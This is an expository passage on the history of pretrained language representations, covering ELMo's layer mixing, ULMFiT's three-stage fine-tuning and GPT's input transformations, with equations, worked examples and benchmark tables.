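The Billion Word corpus is about 4,000 times as large as the tagging data. Language models trained on the tagging data alone brought no gain, so the benefit came from the extra text and not merely the extra network. When Peters, Ammar and colleagues enlarged the tagger without a language model to match TagLM's number of weights, its score fell slightly. The low score in the last row shows how much the frozen vectors still depended on a trained network above them.

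The language models were useful outside news as well. On finding technical terms in scientific papers, they raised F1 from 49.93 to 54.05.

### How ELMo computes a vector

Matthew Peters also led the work on ELMo, which keeps TagLM's two directions but trains them together. For a sentence $t_1,\dots,t_N$, training maximises the sum of the forward and backward log probabilities:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Bigl[\log p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})+\log p(t_k\mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\Bigr]$$

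Each direction has its own two-layer LSTM. The two LSTMs share the input layer, which turns words into vectors, and the output layer, which turns LSTM states into word probabilities. Neither LSTM takes the other's states as input, because those states could reveal the word it has to predict.

ELMo's input layer builds each word's vector from its characters rather than looking it up in a table. It uses 2,048 small filters that each respond to particular letter sequences. Even a word that never occurred in pretraining therefore gets a meaningful vector. GloVe has no vector for a rare form such as "unrewatchable", but a character-based layer can use "un-", "watch" and "-able".

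ELMo therefore has three vectors for each word $k$. The character-based vector $h_{k,0}$ is the same in every sentence, while $h_{k,1}$ and $h_{k,2}$ are the outputs of the lower and upper LSTM layers, with both directions joined. TagLM and CoVe use only the top layer. ELMo takes a weighted sum of all three:

$$\text{ELMo}_k=\gamma\sum_{j=0}^{2}s_j\,h_{k,j}$$

The weights $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma$ scales the whole vector. The task-specific network learns these four numbers from the labelled data, while the language model's own weights stay frozen. Peters and colleagues joined the resulting vector to the word's ordinary input vector, as in CoVe. On SNLI and SQuAD, they got better results by also joining a second ELMo vector to the output of the task-specific network's first recurrent layer.

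The ELMo paper includes the word "play" in two example sentences, "Chico Ruiz made a spectacular play on Alusik's grounder" and "Olivia De Havilland signed to do a Broadway play for Garson". The character-based layer gives "play" the same vector in both, but the LSTMs process different words before it. In the baseball sentence, the forward LSTM reaches "play" after "made a spectacular", and the backward LSTM reaches it after "grounder". In the theatre sentence, the forward LSTM reaches it immediately after "Broadway".

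Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with the following values:

| | Baseball | Theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Character-based layer | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Lower LSTM layer | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Upper LSTM layer | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

The lower layer is the same here because "play" is a noun in both sentences. (In a real network, it would differ somewhat.) If the task has learned weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and a scale of 1, the baseball vector is

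$$0.2\times(1,0)+0.5\times(1,1)+0.3\times(2,0)=(1.3,\;0.5)$$

and the same calculation gives (0.7, 1.1) for the theatre. The layers above now receive different inputs for the two meanings. The real vectors separate them too. When Peters and colleagues searched a corpus for the occurrence of "play" closest to the baseball one, they found a sentence praising a player's "all-round excellent play". The closest one to the Broadway example was about actors with roles "in a successful play".

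### ELMo's gains over baselines and records

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an existing network for each of six tasks. These included semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom, and coreference resolution, which identifies expressions that refer to the same thing. The last column shows ELMo's score minus the best earlier score for a single system.

| Task | Previous record | Baseline | With ELMo | Gain over baseline | Errors removed | Gain over record |
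|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 4.7 | 24.9% | 1.4 |
| SNLI | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 0.7 | 5.8% | 0.1 |
| Semantic roles (F1) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 3.2 | 17.2% | 2.9 |
| Coreference (average F1) | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 3.2 | 9.8% | 3.2 |
| Names (F1) | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 2.1 | 21% | 0.3 |
| SST-5 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 6.8% | 1.0 |

ELMo set a record on all six tasks. On average, it beat the baselines by 2.9 points but the previous records by only 1.5. The two gains are equal on coreference, where the baseline was the record system, and nearly equal on semantic role labeling. They differ most on SQuAD, where the baseline was well below the record and ELMo improved it by 4.7 points. ELMo might also have improved the record system on SQuAD, though perhaps by less, since that system may already have had some of the same information in another form.

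Some of the previous records came from systems that already used contextual vectors. TagLM held the record on named-entity recognition, so ELMo's 0.3-point gain on that task measures only the advance from one frozen language model to the next. CoVe held the record on SST-5, and Peters and colleagues used almost the same classification network, so ELMo's 1.0-point lead compares the two fairly directly. The comparison is not very precise, because the standard deviation over five runs was 0.5. ELMo's 0.1-point lead on SNLI is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.17 and could easily be chance.

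### Was it important to use all the layers?

Peters and colleagues emphasise ELMo's learned mixture of layers. On development data, they compared it with using only the top layer, as in TagLM, and with a nearly equal average of all three layers.

| Task | Baseline score | Gain with top layer only | Gain with average of all layers | Gain with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
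| SNLI | 88.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Semantic roles (F1) | 81.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Mixing the layers consistently helped, but the top layer alone provided most of the gain. On SQuAD, it accounted for 3.9 of the 4.4 points gained.

The lower LSTM layer alone might have done better than the upper one. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained simple linear classifiers on ELMo's frozen vectors for a range of linguistic tasks. The average score was 79.1 with the lower layer, 77.7 with the upper layer and 78.9 with the mixture. The upper layer was better at predicting neighbouring words, which suggests that it had specialised in the pretraining task. In Peters and colleagues' own systems, the learned weights at the input were highest for the lower LSTM layer. Part of the mixture's advantage over TagLM's design may come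 simply from access to that layer.

### Gains with less labelled data

ELMo helped most when labelled data were scarce. In semantic role labelling, Peters and colleagues' network with ELMo scored about as well with 1% of the training data as the baseline did with 10%. The network with ELMo also needed only 10 passes through the data to exceed the baseline's best development score, which the baseline took 486 passes to reach.

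When TagLM was trained on 1% of the labelled sentences, adding language models raised its F1 on names by 3.35 points, from 67.66 to 71.01, compared with 1.06 points on the full training set. But with less training data, the system also had many more errors to remove. The language models removed 10% of the errors with the small training set and 12% with the full one, so in relative terms they helped about equally.

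### Why did language modelling beat translation?

Peters and colleagues compared CoVe with ELMo in two of their own networks. On semantic role labeling, the best version of CoVe raised the development score by 0.6 points and ELMo raised it by 3.2. On SNLI, CoVe added 0.6 points and ELMo added 1.4.

Peters and colleagues also tested what information the frozen vectors contain. To identify a word's sense, they averaged its vectors over all training examples of each sense and assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. ELMo's upper layer scored 69.0 F1 and CoVe's scored 64.7. CoVe's score was below the 65.9 achieved by always choosing the first sense in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, regardless of context. To identify parts of speech, they trained a linear classifier on the vectors. Its accuracy was 97.3% with ELMo's better layer and 93.3% with CoVe's.

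These tests compare two systems that differ in much more than their training task. ELMo learned from about 30 million sentences and CoVe from 7 million. ELMo's LSTM layers have 4,096 units per direction and CoVe's have 300. ELMo builds its word representations from characters, while CoVe starts from GloVe vectors.

The character input alone may explain much of ELMo's lead on grammatical tests. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, trained small classifiers to label words and phrases, for instance with their grammatical role, from frozen vectors. They also tested each system's word layer on its own, without any context:

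| System | Word layer alone (average F1) | With context | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 69.1 | 78.1 | 9.0 |
| ELMo | 75.4 | 84.4 | 9.1 |

The LSTM layers added the same number of points in both systems, so ELMo's final lead of 6.3 points was already present in its word layer. Comparing points slightly understates the contribution of ELMo's LSTMs, which started from a higher score and removed 37% of the remaining errors, compared with 29% for CoVe's. This comparison also doesn't carry over directly to tasks like SQuAD, where the baseline network already had its own character vectors before Peters and colleagues added ELMo.

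Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, removed most of these differences. They trained language models and translation systems on the same English–German corpus, with LSTMs of similar size and whole words as input. They then froze the networks and trained classifiers on their outputs to predict parts of speech and "supertags". There are more than a thousand supertags, and each describes how a word can combine with its neighbours.

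| Training task | Sentences | Parts of speech | Supertags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random LSTM) | 0 | 93.8 | 85.4 |
| Translation | 5 million | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| Forward language model | 5 million | 94.7 | 84.0 |
| Forward and backward language models | 1 million | 96.4 | 92.5 |
| Forward and backward language models | 5 million | 96.6 | 92.6 |

The two-way language models outperformed the translation encoders even when trained on a fifth as much text. Zhang and Bowman suggest that this is because a language model gets feedback at every word, whereas a translation encoder learns only through the decoder. But under equal conditions the language models led by only 0.6 points on part-of-speech tagging, while ELMo led CoVe by 4.0. The training task therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap that Peters and colleagues found. The advantage also depended on using both directions,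 since the forward language model alone did much worse than the translation encoders.

Because the random LSTM also scores highly, a high score on such tests doesn't prove that a network learned about language in pretraining. The random LSTM's states preserve the identity of nearby words, and a classifier with enough labelled examples can memorise which combinations go with which tags. When Zhang and Bowman cut the classifier's training data to 1%, the random network scored lower than a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

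What about complete language-understanding tasks? Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, pretrained the same BiLSTM on many different tasks, froze it and trained a classifier on top for each of the nine GLUE tasks. The average development scores were:

| Pretraining task | Training sentences or pairs | GLUE average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random BiLSTM) | 0 | 68.2 | 16.9 |
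| English–German translation | 3.4 million | 68.1 | 16.7 |
| English–Russian translation | 3.2 million | 68.4 | 16.8 |
| Language modelling, Wikipedia | 4 million | 70.1 | 30.8 |
| Language modelling, Billion Word | 30 million | 70.4 | 30.7 |

Pretraining on translation did no better than random weights, while pretraining on language modelling gained about two points from a similar number of sentences. This lead is unlikely to be noise, since repeated runs of the random network had a standard deviation of 0.4. But about 70% of the gain with the Billion Word corpus came from CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and scores on the other eight tasks rose by less than a point on average. A language model learns which sequences of words are likely, which is close to what CoLA tests. Both translation encoders did better than the language models at rating how similar two sentences are.

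Translation's poor result is hard to reconcile with CoVe's gains. One reason may be that every network in the comparison, including the random one, used ELMo's pretrained character layer as input, and the classifiers also had direct access to that layer, so the baseline already had very good word vectors. Wang and colleagues also had little computing time to tune each system, and translation might have done better with another setup.

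A later experiment with transformers was more favorable to translation as a pretraining task. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, trained five models on the same text in six languages. Two had an encoder and a decoder, like the system behind CoVe. One of these learned to translate and the other to restore damaged text. With frozen weights, the translation model scored 60.5% on English entailment and the other model 48.6%. After fine-tuning, the scores were 62.0% and 57.8%. In models without a separate encoder and decoder, training on translations brought no clear advantage. Li and colleagues trained each model only once and call their evidence tentative, but their results make it hard to argue that translation is inherently a poor source of language knowledge.

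Language modelling's most dependable advantage is that it can use plentiful unannotated text. Liu and colleagues pretrained ELMo's network on each of twelve tasks, using the same small corpus of annotated news. Language modelling averaged 66.5 on their tests, 0.4 points above the best of the other eleven tasks, all of which needed human annotation. Pretraining the language model on the larger Billion Word corpus instead raised its average by 12.4 points, to 78.9. Translation was not among the twelve tasks, but its training data is also limited, because people have to translate every sentence.

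A language model can also learn from the text of a labelled task. For most of their tasks, Peters and colleagues trained ELMo for one more pass over the task's sentences, without the labels, before freezing it. On SNLI, this raised development accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%. Without this step, ELMo would have been only 0.2 points ahead of CoVe, which reached 88.7% in the same network. CoVe's translation encoder would have needed a German translation of SNLI for the same extra training.

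## Fine-tuning whole recurrent language models: from Dai and Le to ULMFiT

CoVe and ELMo provide frozen features, whereas Dai and Le fine-tuned a whole language model in 2015, almost two years before CoVe. The method stayed rare until 2018. Howard and Ruder, who developed ULMFiT, thought that the idea was sound but that researchers hadn't known how to train such models properly.

### Dai and Le's pretrained LSTM

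Dai and Le's main test was IMDb, which has 25,000 labelled film reviews for training, 25,000 for testing and another 50,000 without labels. The reviews average 241 words. An LSTM that predicts the label from its final state has to carry information across a whole review, which was hard to learn from random weights. Training broke down when Dai and Le enlarged the hidden state or passed the error signal back over more words, but it remained stable with pretrained weights.

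| Starting weights | IMDb test error |
|---|---|
| All random | 13.50% |
| word2vec vectors, random LSTM | 10.00% |
| Pretrained as a language model | 7.64% |
| Pretrained to reproduce its input | 7.24% |

Pretraining the classifier as a language model led to 24% fewer errors than starting from word2vec vectors. (The paper's text gives the language model's error rate as 8.98%, which would make the reduction 10%.) Pretraining it to reproduce its input led to 28% fewer errors and narrowly beat the previous record error rate of 7.42%. The resulting classifier correctly labelled as positive a review that called a film "not at all as bad as some people on here are saying", which a classifier based on word pairs got wrong.

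Rotten Tomatoes, with only 10,662 review excerpts averaging 22 words, was too small for pretraining on the task's own text to help. The error was 20.3% with random initial weights, 20.3% after learning to reproduce the input and 21.7% after language modelling. It fell to 16.7% when Dai and Le instead pretrained the LSTM on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews. Word2vec vectors trained on the same Amazon reviews gave 23.3%, so the benefit came from pretraining the LSTM and not just its first layer.

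Dai and Le's results on DBpedia, where the task is to sort Wikipedia abstracts into 14 categories, suggest that part of the IMDb gain may only have made up for poor training. An LSTM that read the abstracts letter by letter had an error rate of 13.64% when trained from random weights and 1.50% after pretraining as a language model. But it reached 1.32% without pretraining when it had to predict the category at every letter instead of only at the end.

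Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, found something similar on IMDb. They trained a BiLSTM with a large vocabulary, backpropagated the error through the entire review and took the maximum of each output over all words. With randomly initialized weights and word vectors, its error was 7.64%, the same as the figure in Dai and Le's table for the pretrained language model. With word2vec vectors that training could update, the error was 6.43%.

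### Transfer between labelled tasks

Researchers also had some evidence that fine-tuning didn't work well for language. In *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* (2016), Mou, Meng and colleagues trained a network on one labelled task, then copied its word vectors and hidden layers into a network for another. The figures below are test accuracies.

| First task | Second task | No transfer | Transfer, fine-tuned | Transfer, frozen |
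|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Sentiment (smaller dataset) | 75.1 | 81.4 | 78.8 |
| Sentiment | Question type | 90.8 | 90.4 | 55.6 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | Entailment (smaller dataset) | 70.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | Paraphrase detection | 69.0 | 68.8 | 66.4 |

Mou and colleagues found that transfer raised scores by 5 to 6 points when both tasks were of the same kind, but did not help when they differed. For detecting paraphrases, frozen layers from SNLI were no better than always giving the more common answer, which would have scored 66.5%. They concluded that transfer in language, unlike in computer vision, depends heavily on how similar the two tasks are.

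However, they used only labelled first tasks, never language modelling. A network can learn to separate good reviews from bad ones while discarding most other information, including what a question asks for. Predicting the next word requires much more of that information. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, later repeated the transfer from SNLI to the same paraphrase task with networks pretrained on large unlabelled corpora. Training on SNLI before the paraphrase task raised development accuracy from 80.1% to 86.0% for GPT and from 69.9% to 74.0% for a fine-tuned version of ELMo. It made little difference for BERT (89.0% without it and 88.5% with it). The failure in 2016 therefore depended partly on the starting network, not only on the pair of tasks.

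Fine-tuned language models had succeeded on a harder task, translation, in the same year. Ramachandran, Liu and Le (2016), in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, used an English and a German language model to initialise the two halves of a translation system. This raised its score on one standard test set from 21.3 to 24.0 BLEU. To counter catastrophic forgetting, they continued to train on language modelling alongside translation. Removing the language modelling objective lowered the validation score by about as much as removing pretraining.

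### ULMFiT's three stages

ULMFiT starts from an ordinary LSTM language model with three layers and uses the same procedure for every classification task.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles containing about 103 million words. During training, dropout randomly sets some of the network's values to zero, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the text.

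In the second stage, the model continues training to predict the next word, but on text from the target task, such as film reviews. This needs no labels. Dai and Le's IMDb system in effect had only this stage, starting from random weights.

The third stage turns the language model into a classifier. Howard and Ruder add two new layers, the only ones that start from random weights. These layers take as input the LSTM's final state, along with the maximum and average of each output over the text. A decisive phrase in the middle of a long review can therefore affect the result directly.

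ULMFiT has three techniques to limit forgetting. The first, which applies in the second and third stages, gives each layer its own learning rate, the number that determines how far each training step changes the weights. If $\theta^l_t$ are the weights of layer $l$ after step $t$ and $\nabla_{\theta^l}J$ is the direction in which changing them would increase the error fastest, then

$$\theta^l_t=\theta^l_{t-1}-\eta^l\,\nabla_{\theta^l}J(\theta),\qquad \eta^{l-1}=\frac{\eta^l}{2.6}$$

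If the top layer has a learning rate of 0.01, the next two layers down have rates of 0.0038 and 0.0015. The lower layers change less because they contain more general knowledge of the language.

The second technique, slanted triangular learning rates, changes the rates over time in both of these stages. The rate rises quickly to a maximum $\eta_{\max}$ and then falls slowly. For $T$ training steps with the peak at step $c=T/10$, the usual settings give

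$$\eta_t=\eta_{\max}\,\frac{1+31\,p_t}{32},\qquad p_t=\begin{cases}t/c & \text{if } t<c\\[2pt](T-t)/(T-c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In a run of 1,000 steps with a maximum learning rate of 0.01, the rate starts at 0.0003, reaches 0.01 at step 100, falls to 0.0052 by step 550 and ends at 0.0003. The high early rates are meant to move the weights quickly into a suitable region, and the lower later rates to refine them.

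The third technique, gradual unfreezing, applies only to the classifier. The new layers start with random weights, so the error signals they pass down are largely random and could damage the pretrained weights. ULMFiT therefore trains only the last layer during the first pass through the data, then adds the next layer down on each later pass until all layers are training.

When Howard and Ruder fine-tuned all layers at once on IMDb, validation error was lowest after the first pass through the data and then rose. With the full ULMFiT procedure, the error stayed stable or improved until late in training. They attribute the rise to overfitting and forgetting, but the error curve doesn't show how much each contributed. A direct test of forgetting would measure how well the network still predicts words after fine-tuning.

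### Test results and the IMDb series

Howard and Ruder trained a forward and a backward model for each task and averaged their predictions. The table compares their test errors with the best earlier results they list. AG News sorts news articles into four topics, and the Yelp datasets contain reviews of businesses.

| Dataset | Previous best | ULMFiT | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 5.9% | 4.6% | 22% |
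| TREC-6 (question types) | 3.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| AG News | 6.57% | 5.01% | 24% |
| DBpedia | 0.84% | 0.80% | 5% |
| Yelp, two labels | 2.64% | 2.16% | 18% |
| Yelp, five labels | 30.58% | 29.98% | 2% |

CoVe had an error rate of 8.2% on IMDb, and ULMFiT made 44% fewer errors. On TREC-6, ULMFiT's lead amounts to one or two of the 500 test questions. Some of the previous records were also not very hard to beat. On AG News, ULMFiT made 24% fewer errors than the previous record, but only 11% fewer than Sachan and colleagues' BiLSTM, which had an error rate of 5.62% without any language-model pretraining.

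Two systems from 2016 shared the earlier record on IMDb. One, by Johnson and Zhang, used LSTMs to represent short regions of text. The other, by Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, combined Dai and Le's kind of pretraining with adversarial training, in which small disturbances of the word vectors make the training examples harder. The BERT results come from Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*

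| Year | System | IMDb test error |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Dai and Le | 7.24% |
| 2016 | Johnson and Zhang | 5.94% |
| 2016 | Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow | 5.91% |
| 2018 | ULMFiT, one model | 5.30% |
| 2018 | ULMFiT, average of two models | 4.58% |
| 2019 | BERT (smaller version) | 5.40% |
| 2019 | BERT (larger version) | 4.86% |
| 2019 | BERT (smaller), further pretrained on IMDb text | 4.37% |
| 2019 | BERT (larger), further pretrained on IMDb text | 4.21% |

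More than half of ULMFiT's lead over the 2016 record came from averaging two models. A single model improved on the record by 0.61 points, and averaging added another 0.72.

BERT did not greatly improve results on this dataset. The smaller version did about as well as a single ULMFiT model, and both versions beat the average of two ULMFiT models only after a step like ULMFiT's second stage. BERT was at some disadvantage because it accepts at most 512 word pieces, and about 13% of the reviews are longer. Sachan and colleagues also reached an error rate of 4.32% in 2019 with a BiLSTM, but they used the test reviews, without labels, as additional training text.

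### Results with 100 labels

ULMFiT's most striking results were with very little labelled data. With 100 labelled reviews and no other IMDb text, its validation error matched that of the same kind of network trained from scratch on 1,000 labelled reviews. When the second stage could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched training from scratch on 10,000. On AG News, 100 labelled articles matched training from scratch on 2,000, or on 5,000 when ULMFiT could also use unlabelled articles.

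The multiples depend on the strength of the network trained from scratch, which was fairly weak. Even with almost all the labelled IMDb reviews, its validation error was 9.93%, compared with a test error of 6.43% for Sachan and colleagues' BiLSTM. A stronger baseline would probably have needed fewer labels to match the pretrained model.

Later work also found that unlabelled task text helped. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 100 IMDb reviews, 0.4% of the training data, and got an error of 17.26%. Further pretraining on IMDb text before fine-tuning reduced the error to 9.23%.

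### Which stage brought the gain?

Howard and Ruder removed parts of ULMFiT one at a time on three datasets. The following validation errors are for forward models only.

| Version | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ULMFiT | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |
| No pretraining on Wikipedia | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
| No language modelling on the task's text | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
| No dropout in the language model | 5.98 | 7.41 | 5.76 |
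| Classifier fine-tuned all at once, with one learning rate | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Classifier trained from scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |

Pretraining on Wikipedia removed 47% of the errors on TREC-6 but only 11% on IMDb and 3% on AG News. TREC-6 has about 5,500 short questions, which is too little text to learn much English from. The larger datasets have enough text to train a fairly good language model on their own. The second stage helped more on these, removing 28% of the errors on IMDb and 12% on AG News.

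Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, found the same with a small transformer. On AG News, it scored 91.75% from random weights, 93.72% after pretraining on books and Wikipedia, and 94.34% after pretraining only on the AG News training text. Pretraining on the task's own text gave better results than the general corpus on seven of ten classification datasets. It did worse on entailment, with 78.4% accuracy on the multi-genre dataset MultiNLI, compared with 82.3% for the general corpus. For topic and sentiment classification, much of the gain from pretraining evidently comes from the pretraining task and doesn't require a huge outside corpus.

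### Was know-how the missing piece?

Howard and Ruder's experiments only partly support their explanation. Simple fine-tuning of the classifier, with all layers trained at once and a single learning rate, achieved 62% of the gain over training from scratch on IMDb, 70% on AG News and 85% on TREC-6. The special techniques supplied the rest, still removing 27% of the remaining errors on IMDb and 17% on TREC-6. These figures slightly understate the value of know-how, because in every case the language model had already been fine-tuned with the new learning rates in the second stage.

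The learning-rate schedule seems to have mattered most. Gradual unfreezing alone lowered the IMDb error by half a point, to 6.37%, and made no difference on the other two datasets. Adding the schedule reduced the IMDb error to 5.04%, almost the final result. Howard and Ruder didn't test the two learning-rate techniques together without gradual unfreezing, so its contribution to the complete recipe is unknown.

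Later transformers needed fewer of ULMFiT's fine-tuning techniques. Sun and colleagues used the slanted triangular schedule with BERT, but giving lower layers smaller learning rates reduced its IMDb error only from 5.42% to 5.40%. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported that gradually unfreezing layers, instead of training them all at once, lowered the average GLUE development score from 83.28 to 82.50.

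Forgetting may also have been a smaller problem than Howard and Ruder believed. Mou and colleagues had found that a large learning rate sped up training without damaging what the network had already learned. With BERT, too high a rate did make training fail, but *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) concluded that forgetting wasn't enough to explain the failed runs. In those runs, the gradients became too small to be useful early in training.

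Howard and Ruder also describe Dai and Le's method as needing millions of documents from the same field as the task. That was true for Rotten Tomatoes, but for IMDb the dataset's own reviews were enough. By 2016, fine-tuned language models had already worked in both classification and translation. ULMFiT's main additions were a better-regularised language model, pretraining on a general corpus, which made small datasets workable, and a procedure that needed little adjustment between tasks.

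### Fine-tuning or frozen features?

ULMFiT and CoVe also differ in pretraining task and network, so ULMFiT's large lead doesn't prove that fine-tuning is better than frozen features. *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) provides a better test because it compares the two methods on the same pretrained networks. The scores are accuracies, except for F1 for named-entity recognition and correlations for the similarity tasks.

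| Task | ELMo, frozen | ELMo, fine-tuned | BERT, frozen | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Entailment (SICK) | 86.3 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Similarity (SICK) | 86.1 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Paraphrases | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

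For named entity recognition and sentiment analysis, it made little difference whether the pretrained model was frozen or fine-tuned. On tasks with two sentences, frozen features were better for ELMo and fine-tuning was usually better for BERT, probably because a transformer can compare every word of one sentence with every word of the other, while an LSTM processes the words in sequence. Fine-tuned ELMo relied on an added attention layer to compare the sentences. Without that layer, its development accuracy on SICK entailment fell from 83.8% to 70.9%.

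ELMo was also difficult to fine-tune. Peters, Ruder and Smith needed ULMFiT's learning-rate techniques to train their best models. In named-entity recognition, fine-tuned ELMo matched the frozen version only with gradual unfreezing, which raised F1 on the development data from 95.1 to 95.5. ULMFiT's techniques were therefore more useful for LSTMs than later results with transformers suggest.

Devlin and colleagues had found a similarly small difference between frozen features and fine-tuning when they tested BERT on recognizing names, but the difference was larger on long reviews. In Sun and colleagues' IMDb experiments, BERT's error rate was 6.79% with a BiLSTM on frozen features and 5.40% with fine-tuning, a 20% reduction.

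Fine-tuning's more consistent advantage was that it needed much less task-specific design. Howard and Ruder showed this only for classifying single texts. They expected tasks such as entailment and question answering to require new ways of pretraining and fine-tuning.

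## GPT: a fine-tuned transformer language model

GPT, released five months after ULMFiT, handled entailment and multiple-choice questions by changing the input instead of the network. For entailment, Radford and colleagues joined the two sentences of each pair into one text and fine-tuned a pretrained language model to classify it. OpenAI's post about the model credited earlier work by Dai and Le with the general approach of pretraining a language model and then fine-tuning it, and presented GPT as an extension of ULMFiT to a transformer and to more kinds of task.

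### The network and its pretraining

GPT is a left-to-right language model with 12 transformer layers. It accepts up to 512 tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Radford and colleagues trained it on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, because they wanted long continuous passages. ELMo's corpus is about the same size, but its sentences are in random order, so a model trained on it can't learn how one sentence follows from another.

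Pretraining adjusts the weights $\Theta$ to maximise the log probability of each token $u_i$ given up to $k$ tokens before it:

$$L_1(\mathcal U)=\sum_i \log P(u_i\mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

To compute this probability, the network turns the preceding tokens $U$ into vectors and passes them through its layers:

$$h_0=UW_e+W_p,\qquad h_l=\text{block}(h_{l-1})\ \text{ for } l=1,\dots,12,\qquad P(u)=\text{softmax}(h_{12}W_e^{\top})$$

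$W_e$ is a table with a vector of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and $W_p$ holds a vector for every position. The model adds each token's vector to the vector for its position and feeds the sum into the first layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model would otherwise have access to the token it must predict. After the last layer, the network scores every token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's vector in $W_e$. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

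### From a sentence pair to a label

Fine-tuning adds one output layer with weights $W_y$. For an input of $m$ tokens, this layer uses only the top layer's vector at the last token, $h_{12}^m$:

$$P(y\mid x^1,\dots,x^m)=\text{softmax}(h_{12}^m W_y)$$

The main objective, $L_2$, is the sum of the log probabilities of the correct labels in the labelled dataset $\mathcal C$. Radford and colleagues added language modelling on the task's own text as an auxiliary objective, with half the weight:

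$$L_3(\mathcal C)=L_2(\mathcal C)+0.5\,L_1(\mathcal C)$$

Ramachandran, Liu and Le had similarly continued language modelling during translation training, to counter forgetting.

An SNLI example in OpenAI's post pairs the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" with the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". The input is a start token, the premise, a delimiter, the hypothesis and an end token. If every word and full stop is one token, the sequence has 26 positions. Attention at "lonely", in position 23, can draw on "crowd", in position 12. Attention at "crowd" cannot draw on "lonely", which comes later, so the premise's vectors contain no information about the hypothesis. Attention at the end token can draw on both sentences, and the model passes that token's vector to the output layer.

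Suppose this vector has only two entries, (2, −1), and the output layer's weights are (0, 1) for entailment, (0.5, 0) for neutral and (1, −1) for contradiction. The dot products are −1, 1 and 3, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. The network correctly predicts contradiction, and the example contributes log 0.867 ≈ −0.14 to $L_2$. Training changes both $W_y$ and the pretrained weights to bring that contribution closer to zero.

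The real output layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights for this task, and the vectors for the start, delimiter and end tokens add another 2,304. All other weights, roughly 110 million, come from pretraining. This estimate is based on the smaller version of BERT, which Devlin and colleagues built to match GPT's size.

Other tasks need a different arrangement of the input. The order of two sentences does not matter when rating their similarity, but a left-to-right network gives different results for each order. GPT therefore processes both orders and adds the two final vectors. For multiple-choice questions, it processes one sequence per answer. In one example from RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese schools, the question is why a girl handed a letter back to the mailman, and there are four reasons to choose from. GPT receives the passage and question four times, each time with a different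 reason at the end. The output layer gives each sequence one score, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities.

### Gains over the previous best

The table lists OpenAI's published scores. A negative number in the last column means that GPT made more errors than the previous best system.

| Dataset | Task | Previous best | GPT | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | Entailment, same genres as in training | 80.6 (3 models) | 82.1 | 8% |
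| MultiNLI, mismatched | Entailment, other genres | 80.1 (3 models) | 81.4 | 7% |
| SNLI | Entailment | 89.3 (5 models) | 89.9 | 6% |
| SciTail | Entailment, science exams | 83.3 | 88.3 | 30% |
| QNLI | Does the text answer the question? | 82.3 | 88.1 | 33% |
| RTE | Entailment, small dataset | 61.7 | 56.0 | −15% |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | 53.3 (9 models) | 59.0 | 12% |
| Story Cloze | Choosing a story's ending | 77.6 | 86.5 | 40% |
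| COPA | Choosing a cause or effect | 71.2 | 78.6 | 26% |
| QQP (F1) | Duplicate questions | 66.1 | 70.3 | 12% |
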